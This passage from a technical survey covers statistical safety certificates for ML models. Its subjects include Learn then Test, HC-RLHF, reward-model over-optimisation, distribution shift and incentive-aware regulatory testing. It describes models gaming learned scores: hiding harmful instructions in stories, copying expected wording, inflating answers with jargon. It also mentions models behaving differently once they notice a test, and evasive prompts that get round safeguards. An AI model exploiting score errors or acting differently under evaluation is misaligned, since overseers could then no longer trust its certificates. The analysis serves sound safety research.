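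The published percentages of certified images are probably too high for new images, although the individual proofs remain correct. Each proof covers one image, so the share of certified images is an estimate from a sample, and a search can overfit to that sample. Researchers in this field commonly tune their methods on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, the trade-offs were worse in every case, though setting aside a fifth of the training images for this may account for some of the difference.

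### Choosing from a fixed menu

Often a developer has already trained a model and only needs to set a threshold, such as how suspicious a prompt must look before a filter blocks it. There are only a few possible settings, so the developer doesn't need a bound that holds for every conceivable network.

*Learn then Test*, by Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues (2025), treats each setting as a hypothesis to test. The developer chooses the menu and a risk limit before seeing the calibration data. For each setting, the method tests the hypothesis that its risk exceeds the limit, then corrects for the number of tests. It returns the settings that pass, with the guarantee

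Pr( every returned setting has a true risk within the limit ) ≥ 1 − δ

The developer can then use the same data to choose any of these settings, such as the most useful one, because the guarantee covers them all. If no setting passes, the method returns none, which is equivalent to No Solution Found.

The correction can need fewer prompts than Bonferroni if the candidates have a natural order. For a filter with 20 possible thresholds, the tester can start with the most cautious and move towards the most permissive, testing each on the same 299 prompts at the full 5% level and stopping at the first threshold that fails. To return any unsafe threshold, this procedure has to pass the first unsafe one in the order. Which threshold that is doesn't depend on the prompts, so the chance of passing it is at most 5%. Bonferroni would need 597 prompts for the same 20 thresholds. If the order is wrong,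 the procedure may stop too early, but the guarantee still holds.

*Reliable algorithm selection for machine learning-guided design* (Fannjiang and Park, 2025) applies the same reasoning to algorithms that propose new proteins or other molecules. Here a menu item is a configuration, made up of the algorithm, its settings and the model it uses to predict each molecule's properties. A configuration succeeds if, for example, at least 10% of its designs beat an existing protein. Nobody has measured the new designs yet, so the method starts from the predictions and uses measured molecules to correct for prediction errors. It weights each measured molecule by how likely the configuration is to produce it, relative to how likely it was to appear in the measured data, much as importance sampling weights old trajectories.

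With probability at least 1 − δ, every configuration this method returns is successful. The guarantee covers a configuration's designs as a group, not any particular molecule. It also requires the exact weights. If the developer has to estimate them, the guarantee no longer applies, though Fannjiang and Park report that the method still frequently picks successful configurations.

### A guarantee on average

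*Conformal Policy Control* also selects from an ordered range of options, but its guarantee is of a different kind. It begins with a policy that the user already accepts as safe and a new one that someone has optimized for performance. A number β limits how much more likely the combined policy can make any action than the safe policy does:

new probability ∝ min( optimized probability, β × safe probability )

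A very small β gives the safe policy, and increasing it moves the policy towards the optimized one, which a very large β gives. The method starts with a small β and gradually raises it. At each step, it estimates the harm from weighted past observations and adds an allowance for the next observation, which it treats as the worst possible. It stops before this total exceeds the user's limit α.

The resulting theorem is

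expected harm ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the largest possible harm from one action. The last term, ε, is a measure of instability: roughly, the average relative change in β when one observation replaces another. With a limit of 1% and harm measured from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 nearly doubles the guaranteed figure, to 1.99%.

The expectation is an average over the calibration data as well as over future actions. A procedure can therefore meet a 1% average by returning a harmless policy nine times out of ten and a policy with a 10% harm rate the tenth time. A Seldonian algorithm with a 1% limit and a δ of 5% could not do that, because it can exceed the limit in at most 5% of runs. But the Seldonian condition doesn't limit how harmful the policy is in those runs, so neither guarantee implies the other. When a lot depends on a single certificate, the probability of failure seems more relevant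 than the average.

The weaker guarantee allows more useful results. In one experiment in the paper, which filtered false statements out of a language model's medical answers, a related method with an average guarantee kept the share of false statements within the limit and retained more true statements than Learn then Test. The paper attributes the difference to the stricter bounds that Learn then Test needs for its high-probability guarantee.

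In another experiment, a language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of a molecule-design problem. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's constraints. Moderate limits on that share, above 60%, improved the search slightly, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The theorem assumes that the starting policy is safe and that the situations the policy meets don't change. It also requires exact weights, which involve a sum over every possible ordering of the observations. That is too much to compute, so the experiments used an approximation that the theorem doesn't cover.

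## What a certificate assumes: a language-model case

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Seldonian method to chatbot training as HC-RLHF. HC-RLHF tests a single candidate once, on safety data that the search hasn't used, so the independence proof applies. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about how the data are distributed, what to measure, and which prompts users will send later. Training a chatbot puts these assumptions in doubt.

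### Reward, cost and a pessimistic margin

RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to fit a language model to people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

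A one-point lead predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time, and a two-point lead predicts 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) scores helpfulness and harm separately, because a single score has to trade one against the other. People judge which answer is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. The helpfulness labels train a reward model, and the harm labels train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Training maximises the average reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below a limit τ, which Safe RLHF sets to zero. Safe RLHF doesn't give a probability that the finished model will meet this limit.

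HC-RLHF adds a margin during training and a safety test afterwards. The training constraint is

mean cost + K × s ≤ τ

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and

K = 4 × t / √B + 2 × t / √n

Here B is the number of answers in each training step, n is the number of safety prompts, and each t is the t-test percentile for that sample size. The first term accounts for the small batches that training uses to estimate the cost. The second is the doubled margin of the earlier Seldonian algorithms. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 because they balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice.

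The first term accounts for most of K. The experiments used 4,000 safety prompts and a δ of 10%. If B is 128, as the published batch settings appear to imply, K is about 0.5, and the doubled test margin contributes only 0.04 of that. A candidate that truly satisfies the training constraint is therefore about half a standard deviation inside the limit. The test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations, so such a candidate will pass almost every time.

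Training enforces the constraint through a penalty whose weight rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once it complies, so nobody has to guess the right weight. The penalty on an answer with cost C is proportional to

C + K × (C² − 2 × mean × C) / (2s)

The second part comes from the standard deviation and grows as C moves away from the mean in either direction. With K at 0.5, an answer that is already two standard deviations safer than average gets a larger penalty if it becomes even safer.

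After training, the cost model scores the candidate's answers to the safety prompts, and the usual t-test checks whether the upper bound on the mean cost is within the limit. The theorem states that if the costs are normally distributed, the algorithm returns a model with a true mean cost above τ with probability at most δ. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero instead of τ. The two agree in the main experiment, where τ is zero, but a test written that way would be too lenient for a negative limit.)

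### Thirty clean trials

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest of their three language models, with 1,000 training prompts, a limit of zero and a δ of 10%. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none broke the limit on a large held-out set of prompts.

If 30 independent trials produce no failures, the exact binomial bound puts the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, so the experiment only just supports the promised 10% limit. The trials also weren't fully independent, because the researchers made each training set by repeatedly drawing prompts from the same pool (bootstrap resampling). Anything unusual about that pool affected every trial.

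The safety test also had no unsafe candidates to catch. These trials show that training with a wide margin produces models well inside the limit, but they are poor evidence of how the test performs on a model just outside it.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits, using a larger model, 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. Safe RLHF produced a model within the limit at 0, −4 and −7, but not at −9 or −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits. Each result comes from a single trial, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one trial is not enough to establish a failure rate. A method that aims exactly at a limit will often land slightly beyond it, so HC-RLHF's wider margin could explain the difference even if the test contributed nothing.

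### A failure too rare to sample

The normality condition fails badly when harm is rare and severe. Suppose 99.8% of a model's outputs have a cost of −1 and the other 0.2% have a cost of +1,000. The mean cost is about +1, so the model is unsafe under a limit of zero. But a sample of 299 outputs has a 55% chance of containing no harmful output. In that case every cost is −1, so the t-test's margin is zero, as it was for the 299 harmless answers, and the model passes with a bound of −1.

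A single bad output would raise the sample average to +2.3, and the model would fail. The chance of a false certificate is therefore 55%, although the stated δ is 5%.

Using Hoeffding's inequality avoids this mistake. The costs span a range of 1,001, so with 299 clean outputs the upper bound on the mean cost is about +70 and the model fails. But even a model whose answers always have a cost of −1 would need about 1.5 million clean outputs to pass.

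Another valid test for this case needs fewer outputs. Before drawing the sample, the tester can decide to treat every cost above −1 as the maximum, 1,000. The mean cost is then at most −1 + 1,001 × (share of outputs with a cost above −1), which is no more than zero if that share is at most 1 in 1,001. The exact bound can establish this with 2,998 outputs if none has a cost above −1.

With larger samples, the t-test still misses failures, but rarer ones. In a sample of 4,000 outputs, the number used in the HC-RLHF experiments, a failure that affects 0.2% of outputs goes unseen in only about one test in 3,000. But a failure that affects 0.01% of outputs, with a cost of 20,000, also gives a mean of about +1, and it goes unseen in 67% of tests.

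### Does a variance penalty favour hidden failures?

HC-RLHF penalises candidates whose costs vary a lot in the data. If a model has a rare failure that hasn't yet appeared in the data, its costs look steady, so the penalty could steer the search towards that model.

Suppose a search compares two finished models on 75 outputs each, with K at 0.5. The first model's costs have a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, with no extreme values, so the model is safe. If the estimates are accurate, its mean plus the margin is +0.2, and the search rejects it. The second is the model with the 0.2% failure. There is an 86% chance that its 75 outputs show no failure, in which case its mean plus the margin is −1 and the search picks it. It then passes a 299-output t-test more often than not. Without the variance penalty, the safe model would have remained eligible and might have been chosen for its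 usefulness.

Reinforcement learning is less vulnerable than this, because the model keeps producing new answers as it trains. HC-RLHF estimates the mean and standard deviation from roughly the last 1,000 costs, and a failure that occurs in 0.2% of answers has an 87% chance of appearing among them. One such failure raises the mean plus the margin from −1 to more than 15, which strongly pushes training to remove it. The penalty therefore works against failures that training encounters often enough, and favours only those that are much rarer or that occur on prompts missing from the candidate data.

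### How far approximate bounds miss

Milder skewness causes fewer errors, and its effect depends on whether the bound is upper or lower. Thomas and colleagues (2015) tested three 95% lower bounds on a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail like that of importance-weighted returns. They ran 100,000 trials at sample sizes from 20 to 2,000. The distribution-free bound was never wrong. The t-test's error rate was below the permitted 5% in small samples and approached 5% in large ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% throughout.

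Those results are for a lower bound, but HC-RLHF requires an upper bound on cost, for which the t-test is less reliable with this kind of skewed data. A lower bound fails when the sample happens to contain too many large values. These also increase the standard deviation, which widens the margin and often prevents the error. An upper bound fails when the sample contains too few large values, which also makes the standard deviation too small and the margin too narrow. By a standard approximation for skewed data, a t-test upper bound on the mean of the same gamma distribution would err about 9% of the time with 20 samples and just over 5% with 2,000.

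Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, directly checked upper bounds on the unfairness of a model that predicted which of 5,278 people convicted of crimes would reoffend. Giguere drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 people each and calculated the bounds under five definitions of unfairness. For every definition, at least 95% of the bounds were above the true value, whether they came from the t-test or Hoeffding's inequality. Each measurement was a yes or a no, so no single person could outweigh the rest. Giguere also combined the bounds cautiously, which left some room for error in the t-test.

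Costs from a learned model probably lie between these cases. The HC-RLHF experiments used limits from 0 to −12, which suggests scores in the tens, so an outlier of +1,000 is unlikely. But if a catastrophic answer scores +20 because the cost model never gives a higher score, the t-test works better only because the score understates the harm.

### A bound on the score

HC-RLHF's theorem is about the average score from the cost model, which is a stand-in for the harm that people care about. If the cost model scores harm wrongly, a chatbot can be harmful even though its certificate is statistically correct.

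Splitting the data doesn't correct the cost model's errors. Fresh prompts expose a candidate that has adapted to the old ones, but the cost model makes the same kinds of mistake on both. Suppose it assigns a low cost to dangerous instructions inside a short story. Training can then lower the cost by teaching the model to put such instructions into stories, and the finished model will do the same on the safety prompts. This can happen without any explicit information about the weakness, because the optimizer favors changes that lower the measured cost.

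The cost model's zero point is also arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so subtracting 5 from every score doesn't change its predictions. Safe RLHF added terms to the cost model's training that pushed the scores of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down. HC-RLHF dropped those terms, so its training objective doesn't determine where zero should be.

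*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a constant offset as an example of a harmless error. If every score is too high by the same amount, a search for the highest-scoring answer still finds the best one. But a safety test compares the score with a fixed limit, so subtracting 5 from every cost could turn a failing model into a passing one, even though it wouldn't change which of two answers looks safer.

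Averaging hides some harm too. An answer with a cost of −20 cancels out four answers with a cost of +5 each. In the HC-RLHF results, the cost model classed 1% to 3% of the trained models' answers as harmful. A model with that rate of harmful answers would probably fail the 299-prompt test, but it can easily meet a limit on average cost.

Some harms may be missing from the score. Thomas and colleagues state that the Seldonian framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. With a cost model, the people labelling answers may also have failed to notice it.

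### Why optimisation makes a learned score less reliable

A score can be accurate for ordinary answers and still overrate the answer a search selects. Suppose each answer's score equals its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 answers will appear 3.5 standard deviations better than the mean, but its true quality will be only 1.8 above it. This is the winner's curse again. Choosing by score still helps here, but choosing with a perfect score would have gained 2.5.

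Quality can also fall as the score rises. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model that gives its three possible outputs probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The score gives 60% of the weight to true acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature, such as an official-sounding tone. The values in the table below are invented for illustration.

| Output | Original probability | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Score |
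|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Rare trick | 2% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 |

For 98% of the original outputs, a higher score means a better answer, so the score would look sound in a check on ordinary data. Now let training change the probabilities by the usual rule,

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(score / λ)

where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

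| λ | Share of the rare trick | Average score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 0.06 | 7% | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 69% | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 0.005 | 99% | 0.58 | 0.30 |

Mild optimisation mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, which stronger optimisation then replaces with the trick. After the best point, the score rises by only another 0.04, while true acceptability falls by almost two thirds.

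In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern, which researchers call over-optimisation. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they could compare the learned score with the gold score it was supposed to match. They tracked the gold score against K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained language model from its starting point. The gold score first rose roughly in proportion to √K, then levelled off or fell.

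Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how this depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Then

true gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit holds however the developer turns the comparisons into a policy. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further training can't raise the limit, and may start to exploit errors in the score.

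More data raises the limit slowly. When p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 300,000 raises it by only about a third. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a gold model of 70 billion weights and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The same reasoning should apply to a cost model that learns from comparisons. The number of harm labels would then limit how much training can reduce actual harm, however low the cost scores go.

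Over-optimisation can reduce accuracy without improving it first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal-reasoning model on a learned or constructed stand-in for good answers. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the stand-in reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The measured divergence was still below 0.01, so an ordinary limit on divergence would have taken effect too late. By the end of training, answers to 141 of 320 held-out examples had changed from right to wrong, and 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

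*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that select among a model's outputs without retraining it. True reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover, depending on whether the score's errors favour the answers that optimisation makes more common. The same paper describes a case in which the measured match between a model's explanations and the reference rose from 23% to 80% after the prompt was changed. The model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

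### What the HC-RLHF scores leave open

Chittepu and colleagues mention over-optimisation of the reward model and keep a divergence penalty partly to limit it. Training puts the same pressure on the cost model, since it lowers that model's score as directly as it raises the reward.

Their results suggest that the training scores overstate the improvement. On one of the larger models, when the cost model classed both answers as safe, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's answer higher than Safe RLHF's 92% of the time. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o mini, a separate language model used to judge helpfulness, chose HC-RLHF's answer 57 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 14 ties. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed.

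On the other larger model, the separate judge preferred HC-RLHF for harmlessness 46 times and Safe RLHF 29 times. If the two were equally harmless, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. HC-RLHF probably reduced harm, but this evidence is much weaker than the cost scores imply, and none of it comes from human judges.

One remedy is to update the score by retraining the reward model on new human feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last. The developer still tests the model with the score that guided its training.

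For certification, it is better to have people grade the candidate's answers to the safety prompts. If they find no harm in 299 random answers, the exact bound applies to harm as they judge it. The graders can make mistakes, but training could not have exploited their judgements of these answers.

When human grading is too expensive for the full safety set, the tester can have people grade a smaller sample and use it to correct the cost model's average score. Average harm equals the average score plus the average difference between harm and score. The tester can bound the average score on many answers and the average difference on the graded sample, dividing δ between the two bounds. Fannjiang and Park's method corrects predictions about new molecules in a similar way. The guarantee requires that neither the candidate nor the cost model has learned from the graded sample.

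### When users change their prompts

Even a perfect measure of harm leaves the question of which prompts to measure it on. HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that the prompt distribution is stationary, meaning that users will send the same mixture of prompts after certification as before. Chittepu and colleagues warn that rare harmful prompts may become common, or that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. (A model that notices the test can also behave differently afterwards, even if the prompts stay the same.)

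Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 0.2% of ordinary prompts and 10% of evasive prompts, which are designed to get around its safeguards. If 2% of users' prompts are evasive, its overall harm rate is 0.4%. It passes the 299-prompt test 31% of the time, and a pass is correct. If the share of evasive prompts later grows to 15%, the harm rate rises to 1.7%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

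Thomas and colleagues made the same assumption about visitors to a website. They note that their guarantees are only approximate when this assumption fails, and that advertisers often retrain their policies daily because visitors change. They also suggest that assuming a stationary environment may sometimes be a bigger error than using a t-test on non-normal data.

Ordinary social change can weaken a guarantee. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) considers a hypothetical classifier that predicts income from data on US states in 2014. The classifier may be less accurate and less fair when reused on the 2018 population.

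### Testing for a different population

Giguere developed Seldonian algorithms for a change that the user can partly describe. They cover demographic shift, in which the shares of certain groups change but the people within each group remain the same statistically. If the user knows the new shares, the algorithm weights each observation by

new share of its group / old share of its group

and calculates the upper bound from the weighted data. It is the same idea as importance sampling, applied to people instead of actions.

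In the chatbot example, each evasive prompt gets a weight of 15/2, or 7.5, and each ordinary prompt a weight of 0.87. Only about six of the 299 prompts would be evasive, so the estimate would depend heavily on those six. The larger weights also widen the range of the data, so the margin from Hoeffding's inequality would grow from 7 percentage points to 53.

Usually the user doesn't know the new shares exactly, so Giguere lets the user specify a range for each group. A numerical search finds the combination of shares that gives the highest upper bound, and the candidate passes only if that bound is acceptable. The guarantee then covers any population whose shares fall within the ranges.

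Giguere tested these algorithms with the student records and the five definitions of fairness between men and women from the earlier grade-prediction experiments, but let the racial mix of the students change. A group that made up 10% of students could become anywhere from 7% to 37% of them. After training each model, Giguere searched for the permitted racial mix that made it most unfair.

The ordinary Seldonian algorithms met the fairness guarantee on the original population, but on the worst permitted population their models were unfair far more often than the 5% allowed. The new algorithms' models were consistently fair on both. However, there were only 25 trials at each amount of data, and 25 trials without a failure can only show that the failure rate is below 11%.

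The best linear model that stayed fair under every permitted mix was generally about five percentage points less accurate than the best one that had to be fair only on the original population. Giguere's algorithms were well below even that lower accuracy, and they usually needed more data before they returned any model. The algorithms are conservative if the true population stays within the user's ranges, but they may not be cautious enough if it doesn't.

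A tester who can collect prompts of each kind can take the simpler approach of testing each kind separately. If the chatbot must pass one 299-prompt test on ordinary prompts and another on evasive prompts, a certificate that its harm rate is below 1% holds for any mixture of the two. The error level stays at 5% without a correction for running two tests, because a chatbot that breaks the limit on some mixture must have a harm rate of at least 1% on one kind of prompt, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that kind. The chatbot in the example would almost certainly fail on the evasive prompts.

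Not every change can be described in terms of groups. Giguere also proposes algorithms for more general shifts, with similar gains in safety and losses in accuracy. One version limits how much the relative frequency of any event can vary. If no set of prompts can become more than three times as common, for example, the harm rate can at most triple. The tester would then have to show that the harm rate before the change is below a third of 1%, which takes 898 prompts with no harmful answers. But a way of phrasing harmful requests that was absent before certification exceeds any such limit, so no number of harmless answers to the old prompts can cover it.

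## When the developer decides what to submit

A regulator tests only the models that developers submit. The error level δ limits how often an unsafe model passes, but the share of unsafe models among those that pass also depends on how many unsafe ones developers submit. Let q be the share of submitted models that break the requirement, a the chance that one of these passes, and b the chance that a model that meets the requirement passes. Then

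share of false certificates among passes = q × a / ( q × a + (1 − q) × b )

For the earlier mix of 1% and 0.1% models in the 299-prompt test, a is 4.95% and b is 74%. If nine in ten submissions are unsafe, the formula gives the same result as before: 38% of the models that pass are unsafe. If 99 in 100 submissions are unsafe, that share rises to 87%. If developers submit only safe models, it is zero, however lenient the test is.

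Developers often know more about their models than the regulator does, and they can weigh the cost of a test against the value of a pass. Training a model on the test can raise *a*, but the decision to submit changes the share even when *a* stays fixed.

### When bluffing pays

Drug regulators face the same problem. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) imagine companies that know whether their drugs work and a regulator that doesn't. A company pays $10 million for a trial. A useless drug has a 5% chance of approval, and a useful one has an 80% chance.

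If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug that has a 5% chance of approval can expect to earn $5 million from a $10 million trial. It would lose money on average, so it doesn't apply, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion under the same test, the company can expect to earn $50 million, a gain of $40 million after paying for the trial, so it applies. If companies submit 20 useless drugs for every useful one, the regulator approves one useless drug for every 0.8 useful ones on average, and 56% of approved drugs are useless.

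A stricter test can keep the bluffers out. If a useless drug has only a 0.5% chance of approval, the $1 billion prize is worth $5 million on average, and applying loses money again. In general, bluffing loses money when

δ < C / R

where C is the cost of the test and R is the value of a pass. The economist Aleksey Tetenov analysed this limit in 2016.

Bates and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to simplified versions of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval rules, assuming the final trials cost $50 million in total. The table shows how much a company would gain or lose on average by submitting a placebo.

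| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with stronger evidence | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| At least one success in two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

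The FDA is usually stricter than the last rule, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. The table probably overstates the temptation because it assumes that a useless drug earns as much as a useful one. In practice, insurers may refuse to pay for a useless drug, and patients may sue.

With software, the test can cost very little compared with the value of a pass. Suppose graders charge $10 a prompt and a pass is worth $10 million. The 299-prompt test costs $2,990, and a developer who submits a model with a 1% harm rate can expect to earn about $495,000. The test would have to require about 720 clean prompts to make submitting that model unprofitable, and a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would then pass only 49% of the time. A regulator could instead keep the 299 prompts and charge an application fee of about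 $500,000.

Charging the fee for every attempt also discourages retries. If one attempt with fresh prompts loses money on average, so does any series of them, even though each retry raises the chance of eventually passing.

### E-values

A pass-or-fail test pays the developer everything or nothing. A regulator could instead let the reward grow with the evidence, for example by capping how much a company may earn from its drug. Bates and colleagues study a menu of such payoff rules. The company chooses a rule f, pays C for the trial, and may then earn up to f(data). (The FDA doesn't cap profits, so this is a proposal and not a description of current practice.)

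They use e-values to find which menus make bluffing unprofitable. An e-value is computed from data, is never negative, and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. Here the hypothesis is that the drug is useless, or that the model breaks the requirement. An e-value is like the payout from a $1 bet against that hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect to make a profit, so a large payout is evidence against the hypothesis.

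One e-value for the harm rate starts at 1. Multiply it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, for each harmless answer, and by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, for each harmful one. These factors compare how likely each answer is from a model with a harm rate of 0.1% and from one with a harm rate of 1%. If the true harm rate is 1%, the average factor is

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

and a higher harm rate makes it smaller. After 299 clean prompts the e-value is 15. If one of the 299 answers is harmful, it is only 1.5.

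The main result is that bluffing is unprofitable exactly when every payoff rule on the menu, divided by the cost of the trial, is an e-value. The proof takes two steps. A company with a useless drug can't profit on average if

average of f(data) ≤ C

for every rule f and every useless drug. Dividing by C gives

average of f(data)/C ≤ 1

Since payoffs are never negative, this is the definition of an e-value. Both steps also work in reverse, so any menu of e-values multiplied by C deters bluffing.

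A developer with a useless drug has probability δ of passing a pass-or-fail test and earning R, so R/C can be at most 1/δ. If a trial costs $10 million and δ is 5%, the regulator would have to cap earnings at $200 million. Under the e-value for harm rates, a developer could earn 15 times the cost of the test after a clean run, but only 1.5 times after one harmful answer.

Bates and colleagues also prove that these menus give the best worst-case result for a regulator who doesn't know how many applicants are bluffing. If bluffing is profitable, the scheme will do more harm than good once enough applicants bluff. If it isn't, the worst outcome is that nobody applies.

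If the benefit to society grows in proportion to a useful drug's earnings, the best of these menus offers every e-value. A company that wants the highest average earnings will then choose an all-or-nothing test with an error level of C/R, the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval, so companies with more to gain face a stricter test. If approval is worth only five times the cost of the trial, the error level is 20%, which lets more useful drugs through than the usual 5%.

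### What the decision to apply reveals

A regulator can also limit the share of useless drugs among those it approves without knowing what share of applicants have one. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) show how in a companion paper, *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*. A company applies only if it expects at least to break even, so its overall chance of approval must be at least C/R. The chance that its drug is both useless and approved is at most δ. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

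share of useless drugs among approvals ≤ δ × R / C

If the regulator sets δ at a quarter of C/R, at most 25% of approved drugs will be useless. The paper suggests roughly this level for drug trials. A much looser level would be risky, because companies abandon an estimated 30,000 candidate drugs for every one that reaches the final trials, and they could then decide to put some of those into trials.

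The limit holds if applicants as a group can expect to recover the cost of their trials, even if companies misjudge some drugs. But in the example with $10 prompts, a pass is worth more than 3,000 times the cost of the test. With δ at 5%, this puts the formula's limit far above 100%, so the regulator learns nothing from the developer's decision to apply.

Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024) tighten the limit in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*. With a cost of 10, a reward of 25 and a δ of 20%, the earlier formula allows up to half of all approvals to be useless, while theirs allows up to 37.5%. A more precise version also uses the chance that a useful drug passes. That version can't be tightened without more information about the applicants, because some mix of applicants would produce exactly the share of useless approvals it allows.

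They also consider risk-averse companies. Such a company needs better odds before it will pay for a trial, so a regulator can keep the same share of false approvals with a looser test. But a regulator who underestimates companies' risk aversion may set a test so strict that nobody applies, and one who overestimates it may let bluffers in. Deterrence is also stronger when useless products earn less after approval, as they would if customers soon discovered that they didn't work.

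### Trial size, menus and early stopping

Companies can also choose how much evidence to collect. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model companies that decide how many patients to enrol and pay for each one. They identify a critical error level at which a company breaks even if its drug is only as good as existing treatments. At any stricter level, only companies with better drugs apply, so there are no false approvals left to prevent, and tightening the test further just keeps useful drugs out. The best error level is therefore never below the critical one.

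Making the test easier can raise the failure rate among useful drugs in trials, even though more useful drugs are approved overall. This is because companies whose drugs are only slightly better than existing ones start to apply, and their drugs often fail.

Hossain and colleagues put public cost and revenue figures for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines into their model. The usual 5% was close to the critical level for drugs with roughly median revenue. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, the critical level was between 10% and 20%. These results show that 5% is plausible under the model, but they don't test whether companies behave as it predicts.

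The figures also include research costs, and the median fixed cost for a cancer drug was about $650 million. A company that has already spent that money will ignore it when deciding whether to pay for the trial, so the figures overstate how much the test deters bluffing. An AI developer is in the same position once it has paid for a training run.

A single error level can't suit both confident and doubtful applicants. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) propose a menu of tests with different costs and rewards. Suppose approval is worth $100 million and companies can choose between two trials:

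| Trial | Cost | Chance that a useless drug passes | Chance that a useful drug passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | $30 million | 5% | 80% |
| Strict | $10 million | 0.5% | 46% |

A company reveals how confident it is in its drug by the trial it chooses. If it is 90% sure the drug works, it can expect a profit of $42.5 million from the lenient trial and about $31 million from the strict one, so it chooses the lenient trial. If it is only 40% sure, it can expect $5 million from the lenient trial and about $9 million from the strict one, so it chooses the strict trial. A company that knows its drug is useless would lose money on either.

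Shi and colleagues prove that a suitable menu can do as well as a regulator who knew every applicant's confidence, for a negligible extra cost. The proof assumes that companies maximise their average profit and that the regulator can set the costs and rewards as well as the error levels.

Real trials produce results gradually. If a company can check an ordinary test after every patient and stop as soon as it passes, a useless drug has many chances to pass by luck. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the e-value result to this case. If the company collects its reward when it stops, bluffing is unprofitable exactly when the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process, a running score that is an e-value no matter when the company stops.

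With the running e-value for harm rates, a model with a harm rate of 1% or more has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, so a developer can watch the score and stop at 20 while δ stays at 5%. Reaching 20 takes 332 clean prompts instead of 299, but one harmful answer adds about 255 prompts instead of ending the test.

The regulator can also let the company earn in stages. A bluffer's chance of reaching a score of x is at most 1/x, so a reward of r at that score is worth at most r/x to the bluffer on average. If entry costs $10 million, the regulator could allow $10 million of earnings at a score of 4 and another $60 million at a score of 8, because a bluffer would then earn at most 10/4 + 60/8 = $10 million on average, no more than the cost of entry. This would suit a product whose release widens as evidence accumulates. Chugg and colleagues assume that the company pays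 to enter but not for each round of data.

### Should the rule be secret?

A company can't judge its chances of passing if it doesn't know the test, so all of these schemes depend on a public rule. Keeping the rule secret is more attractive when applicants could use it to calculate their result in advance.

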